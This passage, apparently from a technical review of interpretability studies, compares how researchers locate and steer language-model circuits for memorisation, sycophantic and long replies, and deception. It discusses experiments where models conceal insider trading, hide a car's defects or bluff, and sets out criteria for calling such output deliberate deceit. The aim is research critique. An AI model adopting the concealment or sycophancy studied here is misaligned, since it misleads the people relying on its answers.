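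The controls were the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features in the cluster. They show that the chosen pair had more effect than other features already selected for changing the outcome, but not how it compares with unrelated features. The test of all ten features has the same limitation, because its 100 control groups came from the remaining 102 features on the list. The reported p-values below 0.001 for the pair must depend on an assumed distribution, because ranking one pair against 28 others can't give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.03.

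Lim and colleagues also used only one steering strength. By their formula, suppressing a feature changes its activation from $x$ to $-4x$, a much stronger intervention than setting it to zero.

### What evidence of a deceptive mechanism would look like

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. A misleading output alone isn't deceit. For example, if one coin flip determines whether a system trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits doing so, a quarter of the runs will look deceitful, even though the system didn't choose the false reports for their effect on anyone.

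Shkolnikov's framework asks for evidence on four points:

- **Commitment:** If a claim depends on an earlier hidden choice, that choice must have existed before the model reported it.
- **Preference:** The model must have favoured the misleading answer before sampling picked a token.
- **Utility:** It must have favoured that answer because misleading the recipient brings some advantage.
- **Origin:** To attribute the strategy to the model itself, one must rule out the prompt and the training data as its source.

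The circuit studies provide little evidence about earlier hidden choices, because they examine the model as it answers. Some do provide good evidence of which answer the model prefers. Campbell and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" directly, and Pandey always took the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the false answers in either study.

None of the four studies tests utility by varying what the recipient already knows or what the model would gain. Shapira and colleagues' grader experiment comes closest, but it used other models, and its result suggests that sycophantic agreement isn't aimed at the user who reads the reply. Giving the model a motive isn't enough to test utility either. When concealment protected the gains of Shkolnikov's simulated trader, an instruction to maximise returns raised Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealment by 12 percentage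 points. In an exploratory comparison where concealment would forfeit the gains, the same instruction still raised it by 3 points.

The strategy comes from the prompt in the studies by Campbell, Huan, Lim and their colleagues. Pandey's sycophancy prompts don't ask the model to agree, but it could have learned to do so during training. Merrill and Srivastava identified the heads they link to deceptive commitment in situations where the model has a real incentive to mislead, but that incentive also comes from the prompt.

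An experimenter could also use the utility criterion to test the heads, by silencing them in two versions of a situation, one where the recipient already knows the truth and one where they don't. If the heads support deception, silencing them should reduce false answers mainly when the recipient doesn't know the truth. If it reduces false answers equally in both versions, the heads more likely help the model produce false answers in general, or follow an instruction to give them.

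## How the methods for memorisation, long responses and deception compare

Lasy and colleagues studied memorisation, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues studied long responses, and Merrill and Srivastava studied deception. All three teams swapped activations between the two sides of a contrast pair, but their methods differ in most other respects.

| | Memorisation | Long responses | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
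| Stretch of output scored | One token | A whole reply of about 128 tokens | One sentence of reasoning |
| Contrast pair | Two similar prompts with different next tokens, or one prompt with two different last tokens | Two prompts that call for opposite behaviour, with the model's replies | One text with a deceptive and an honest continuation |
| Source of the label | The training text | The prompt's wording and a judge model | The environment's rules and hidden state |
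| Part of the model searched | Edges between heads and MLP layers | Attention heads | Attention heads |
| Search method | EAP-IG, then the fewest edges that reach 85% faithfulness | Patching, attribution patching or knockouts, then the top few per cent of heads | Attribution patching, then a growing set of heads until the sentence's per-token probability halves |
| Measure of success | Logits, or how often a given token ranks first | A judge's marks for behaviour, relevance and fluency in new text | Probability of the original sentence, plus the deception rate in new text for one model |
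| Controls | Random edges, zero and mean ablation | Random heads, heads chosen by probes, all heads | Random heads, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences, a push towards deception |
| Transfer tested | Between the two tasks, and from Wikipedia to code, emails and web pages | To other datasets for the same behaviour | From a card game to other environments |
| Model size | 125 million parameters | 10.7 to 14 billion | 7 to 20 billion |

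These measures of success have no common scale, so a faithfulness of 0.95 on one token can't be compared with a 96% success rate at producing verse. The smallest model in the deception study is also 56 times the size of GPT-Neo-125M, so a difference between two findings could be due to the models as easily as to the behaviours.

The findings also depend on which part of the model each team searched. Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier studies had placed memorised text either in MLP layers or in attention heads. Some of that disagreement arises because the studies searched different places. Chang and colleagues, for example, searched only MLP neurons. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), the method for long responses, ranks only attention heads, as does the deception study, so neither gives any evidence that MLP layers matter less than heads.

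### What each contrast isolates

A patch carries over everything that differs between the two members of a pair at the chosen component, so the result depends on what the pair holds constant. GCM's pairs for verse differ in one word of the instruction, before the model has written anything. A head can therefore score highly because it shapes the lines of the poem, or only because it passes on information about the word "verse".

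Merrill and Srivastava hold the whole text constant up to the juncture, which rules out differences in the prompt but also limits what their patching can detect. In a transformer that generates text, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the honest and deceptive sentences first differ at token $t$, the two runs are identical up to token $t-1$, and swapping activations there changes nothing. The model predicts token $t$ from its activations at token $t-1$, so the patch can't change the probability of token $t$.

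For example, a car seller's reasoning might continue "I should conceal the leak" or "I should disclose the leak". The two versions are identical before "conceal", so patching can't make that word less likely. Patching first affects the word after "conceal", where the patched activations come from the "disclose" version. The selected heads therefore carry a choice forward after the model has written it.

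Lasy and colleagues' Branch pairs have the same structure, because their two prompts differ only in the last token. Their Decision pairs differ earlier, so they could in principle identify what leads to the choice. In this respect, the deception study resembles the search for how a recitation continues, although it studies commitment. At a juncture, the same internal state can lead to either sentence, and sampling picks between them. Finding what makes deception likely requires two texts whose internal states differ before the choice.

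### Fixed text and free generation

Under teacher forcing, a patch changes how probable a text is but not what the model writes. Suppose a model deceives in 60% of runs, and one particular deceptive sentence appears in 0.1% of runs. If a patch makes that sentence impossible and leaves the relative probabilities of all other continuations alone, the deception rate becomes

$$\frac{0.600-0.001}{1-0.001}=0.5996$$

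which is almost exactly what it was.

In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, patching honest activations into the selected heads more than halved the per-token probability of the deceptive sentence in the card game, but steering the same heads while the model wrote freely lowered the deception rate by less than a fifth. The interventions also differ, so the difference in how success was measured doesn't explain the whole gap, but the second result is the better guide to behaviour.

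GCM also ranks heads using fixed replies, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then test the ranking on text that the steered model writes. Lasy and colleagues did not let the patched model continue, so their results don't show how long a blocked recitation stays blocked.

A gain on fixed answers can also have an unintended cause. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that steering vectors that seemed to control judgements about social norms were largely controlling the answer letter. They built the vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. With "expected" as A, "taboo" as B and "normal" as C, the vectors still moved the models towards the original letters, by 3.00 units of log-probability on average, and slightly away from the intended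 meanings, by 0.33.

The result varied by dataset, and on one set of moral judgements the vectors mostly followed the meaning. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores and open-ended replies can lead to different conclusions about the same intervention. The objection about wording applies less to Merrill and Srivastava's heads, because the card game shares no action names with the car sale or the job negotiation. It applies more to GCM's sycophancy prompts, since every pair swaps "love" for "hate" in one template.

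### Necessary and sufficient components

Lasy and colleagues used both noising, which tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising, which tests whether it is sufficient. GCM tests only whether the heads it identifies are sufficient to produce a behaviour. Merrill and Srivastava's patching tests only whether a sentence depends on the heads they studied.

Redundancy can make the answers very different. Suppose ten heads each add one unit of a signal for refusal, and the model refuses when the total reaches four. Any four heads are sufficient, so there are 210 sufficient sets of four. No single head is necessary, and an experimenter would have to remove seven to stop the refusal. If the experimenter can also multiply a head's output by four, any single head is sufficient.

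The steering results for verse in Qwen1.5-14B look somewhat like this. The table gives success rates for difference-in-means steering.

| Heads steered | Chosen by activation patching | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of heads, normal strength | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of heads, normal strength | 46% | 2% |
| All heads, normal strength | 94% | 94% |
| Best result with at most 10% of heads, any strength | 82% | 98% |

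At normal strength, the choice of heads mattered a great deal when the researchers steered half of them, which is good evidence that some heads carry more of the signal for verse than others. But no set of 10% or fewer was sufficient at that strength. At ten times normal strength, one random set of 6% of the heads produced verse more reliably than any set of up to 10% chosen by activation patching. The random set may have included useful heads by luck, but success at high strength is still weak evidence about which heads the model normally uses.

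A component can also be necessary for one way of doing a task but not another. The three heads that Minegishi and colleagues zeroed in Gemma-4-26B were necessary when the model answered directly, but not when it reasoned in writing. General damage is unlikely to explain the loss, because zeroing these heads hurt performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, more than zeroing three random heads did. Redundancy may also explain why the heads that Pandey found in two 70B models had some effect when patched but were not clearly necessary.

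Both GCM and the deception study rank heads one at a time, which can make a head look unimportant when others carry the same signal. When heads act in series, adding their individual scores can instead overstate their combined effect. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which $u$ affects $v$ and $v$ affects the output. Patching either one alone produces the full effect. Patching both produces the same effect, because the patch on $v$ overwrites whatever arrives from $u$, so adding the two scores would count it twice. Asiaee therefore uses individual scores only to choose candidates, then measures the effect of the whole set directly. Merrill and Srivastava also measure heads together, testing growing sets of them.

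### Whether suppression transfers better than induction

Taken together, the three studies seem to suggest that suppressing a behaviour transfers to new settings better than inducing it. The argument would run as follows:

1. For memorisation, blocking recitation transferred to other kinds of text, and inducing it transferred less well.
2. For deception, heads chosen in a card game also suppressed deceptive sentences in other environments.
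3. For long responses, steering that induced a behaviour worked less well on new datasets.
4. These are comparable measurements, so the pattern reflects how language models are organised.

The evidence for the first premise depends on which token we measure. Noising a Branch prompt should lower the memorised token's score and raise that of the model's own token, and denoising should do the reverse. The next table shows each change in Lasy and colleagues' results for the 141-edge Decision circuit as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

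| | Wikipedia | GitHub | Enron emails | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising: fall in the memorised token | 100% | 101% | 124% | 100% |
| Noising: rise in the model's own token | 60% | 63% | 62% | 51% |
| Denoising: fall in the model's own token | 99% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Denoising: rise in the memorised token | 66% | 59% | 48% | 49% |

Patching almost completely removes whichever token was ahead, but raises the other by only half to two-thirds of the gap. On average, the memorised token rises by 56% of the gap and the model's own token by 59%, so for this circuit, inducing recitation is about as hard as inducing the model's ordinary continuation. Blocking memorisation appears easier than inducing it because the comparison is between a token that falls and a token that rises.

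The 14-edge Branch circuit gives one real exception. On emails, it raised the model's own token by 67% of the gap and the memorised token by 5%. The figures were 34% and 32% on GitHub, and 17% and 22% on Common Crawl.

Random disturbance can easily stop a token from being the model's top prediction, but it rarely makes a particular token the top prediction, because that token must become more probable than about 50,000 others. Random disturbance is even more likely to disrupt an exact sentence and even less likely to produce one, because a disturbance at any token lowers the probability of the whole sentence.

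The second premise is true, but it gives no comparison, because Merrill and Srivastava did not try to induce deception. It is also unclear how much of the suppression is specific to honesty. In the card game, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences produced 56% to 89% of the reduction that honest activations did, depending on the model. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that replacing activations is itself disruptive, because the donor sentences differ in content and action. They also acknowledge that their score favours the original sentence's own activations.

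The third premise leaves out the GCM study's only suppression task, reducing sycophancy, which transferred worst of the three tasks. This result doesn't establish the reverse pattern either, because the new sycophancy prompts were about opinions on language technology, which are very different from critiques of a haiku. However, the judge accepted only fluent and relevant replies, so a model could not pass by producing damaged text.

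That requirement is the best safeguard in any of the three studies against mistaking general disruption for a specific effect. The comparison with random edges in the memorisation study shows that patching just any 141 edges doesn't work, but the chosen edges could still matter for all text. The comparison with random heads in the deception study has the same limitation. Unrelated deceptive activations are a more informative control because they disturb the same heads. Compared with this control, honest activations have a clear additional effect in the two Qwen models but little in GPT-OSS-20B.

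The fourth premise also fails because the scores aren't comparable. Lowering the probability of an exact output transfers well in two of the studies, but general disruption would produce the same result. None of the three studies shows that models suppress behaviours through shared components and induce them through specialised ones.

### How circuits depend on the test and the prompts

In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues argued in *Transformer circuit evaluation metrics are not robust* that a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers measure it. According to Lasy and colleagues' summary, the score changes with the type of component, the values that replace its activations, the token positions and the direction of patching. The best circuit for a task therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

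Results from Lasy and colleagues, who used the software from that study, illustrate the point. The following table shows faithfulness scores for the Decision circuit, calculated with the usual formula from their published logits. The noising column uses the difference between the two tokens' logits, and the denoising column uses the logit of the model's own token.

| Values placed on the circuit's edges | Noising | Denoising |
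|---|---|---|
| From the paired prompt | 0.96 | −0.50 |
| Zeros | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Average over clean prompts | 0.65 | −2.89 |
| Average over corrupted prompts | 0.63 | −2.93 |

The same circuit does almost perfectly in one test but poorly in the denoising test. There, clean values from the paired prompt should have raised the logit of the model's own token from 9.40 to 13.02, but they lowered it to 7.6. Setting the edges to zero brought the logit closer to 13.02. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the circuit relies on carefully matched prompts, which fits the noising results but not the denoising results.

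The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026) reports an experiment that deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was addition. The other was entity binding, which means recalling which object the prompt had placed in which box. EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges had these faithfulness scores:

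| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks because it contains parts of two different circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% are in neither. A high faithfulness score does not indicate whether a circuit is mixed in this way.

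This suggests another explanation for Lasy and colleagues' results from testing each circuit on the other task. Their Decision pairs involve varied choices, such as "who" against a full stop, or "in" against "at". If the model handles these in several ways, the Decision circuit could be a mixture that happens to include what the Branch task needs. The Decision circuit would then work on the Branch task, and the more uniform Branch circuit would fail on the Decision task, even if neither had a special role in starting a recitation.

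One-way transfer is also common between versions of the same task. The study compared 136 pairs of variants, which differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task and 0.27 on recalling the eighth. Since nearly two-thirds of these pairs transferred only one way, a similar asymmetry between starting and continuing a recitation is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms.

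GCM and the deception study also average over examples before choosing heads, so the same problem could affect them. In the card game, the model might bluff because of a calculation about the opponent's hand or simply because it holds no cards of the required rank, and it might handle these cases differently. The study proposes grouping examples by their edge scores first, then finding a circuit for each group.

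### Finding a behaviour and changing it

Much of the practical interest in circuits comes from the hope that knowing where a behaviour arises will show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this for facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

1. Add noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
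2. Restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and record how much of the right answer's probability returns. This is the tracing effect.
3. Separately, edit the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, and record how well the edit works.
4. Compare the two results for 652 facts.

The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), so edits worked a little less well on facts that tracing located there.

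The editing method's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the paper reports similar results with other editing methods, measures and models, so the lack of variation probably isn't the whole explanation. Tracing did help somewhat when the edit, like tracing, aimed to restore the right answer despite the noise, but the choice of layer was still much more important.

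Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their results as stronger than these because locating heads improved steering when they changed only a few of them. They acknowledge that steering every head worked just as well for some models and tasks. They expect locating heads to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several behaviours at once, but did not test this.

Asiaee's study gives a more general reason why finding and changing a behaviour can come apart. It compares a base model with a specialist, a copy fine-tuned for one subject, and patches the specialist's activations into the base model on the same input. Training only the weights near the patched components is a further step, and for suitable losses the best result it can achieve satisfies

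$$R_{\text{local}} \le R_{\text{specialist}} + L\,(\delta+\varepsilon)$$

where $R$ is the average loss and $L$ converts a difference in outputs into a difference in loss. The patching gap $\delta$ measures how far the patched model's outputs are from the specialist's. The training gap $\varepsilon$ measures how closely the trainable weights can reproduce the patched model. Patching experiments give information about $\delta$ but none about $\varepsilon$.

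In Pythia-410M, patching five components recovered more than 90% of the specialist's gain in answer likelihood on both general-knowledge and biomedical questions. But when Asiaee trained small add-on modules of equal size in different places, their performance depended on more than location.

This is most relevant to Lasy and colleagues' suggestion that safeguards should target the circuit that triggers recitation. Even if they have found such a circuit, changing the weights around it may not be the best way to stop recitation. GCM and the deception study avoid part of this problem because they intervene on activations while the model runs and test that intervention directly.

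### What each method could borrow

The memorisation study could also use the control with unrelated activations. An experimenter would take a prompt that makes the model continue a memorised passage, and replace the values on the circuit's edges with values from recitations of other passages. The model should still continue the original passage if the edges carry a general signal to recite, but stop if they mainly carry the identity of the latest word. The existing experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because their corrupted prompts change both the word and whether the model is reciting.

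The deception study could use a score like GCM's, which compares two replies, because it already has an honest and a deceptive sentence for each juncture. Patching that causes general damage should make both sentences less likely, while patching that adds a signal for honesty should make the deceptive sentence less likely relative to the honest one. The honest activations would have to come from other traces, because patching a sentence's own activations back into it changes nothing.

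A study of deception could also use something like the Decision pairs to look for what happens before the choice. Merrill and Srivastava have estimated deception rates for about 1.46 million points in their traces. An experimenter could take two traces from the same situation, cut one where the rate is high and the other where it is low, and patch only the last token of each. The two traces would also differ in wording, so the experiment would need control pairs whose wording differs as much but whose deception rates are equal.

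GCM could use the deception study's stricter separation of data, which chooses the heads on one set of examples and tests them on others. Grouping the prompts first would also show whether requests for verse about sorrow depend on the same heads as requests for verse about time.

Edge tracing would add the most to the deception study, because a list of heads doesn't show what information they use. In the car sale, the prompt lists the known defects, so if a head helps the seller conceal an oil leak, some of its input should trace back to that entry or to the stated goal of closing the sale. If its input comes almost entirely from the last few words of the reasoning, it is more likely to be finishing a sentence the model has already begun. EAP-IG needs inputs that line up token by token, so the experimenter could start with honest and deceptive sentences of equal length and score each position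 separately.
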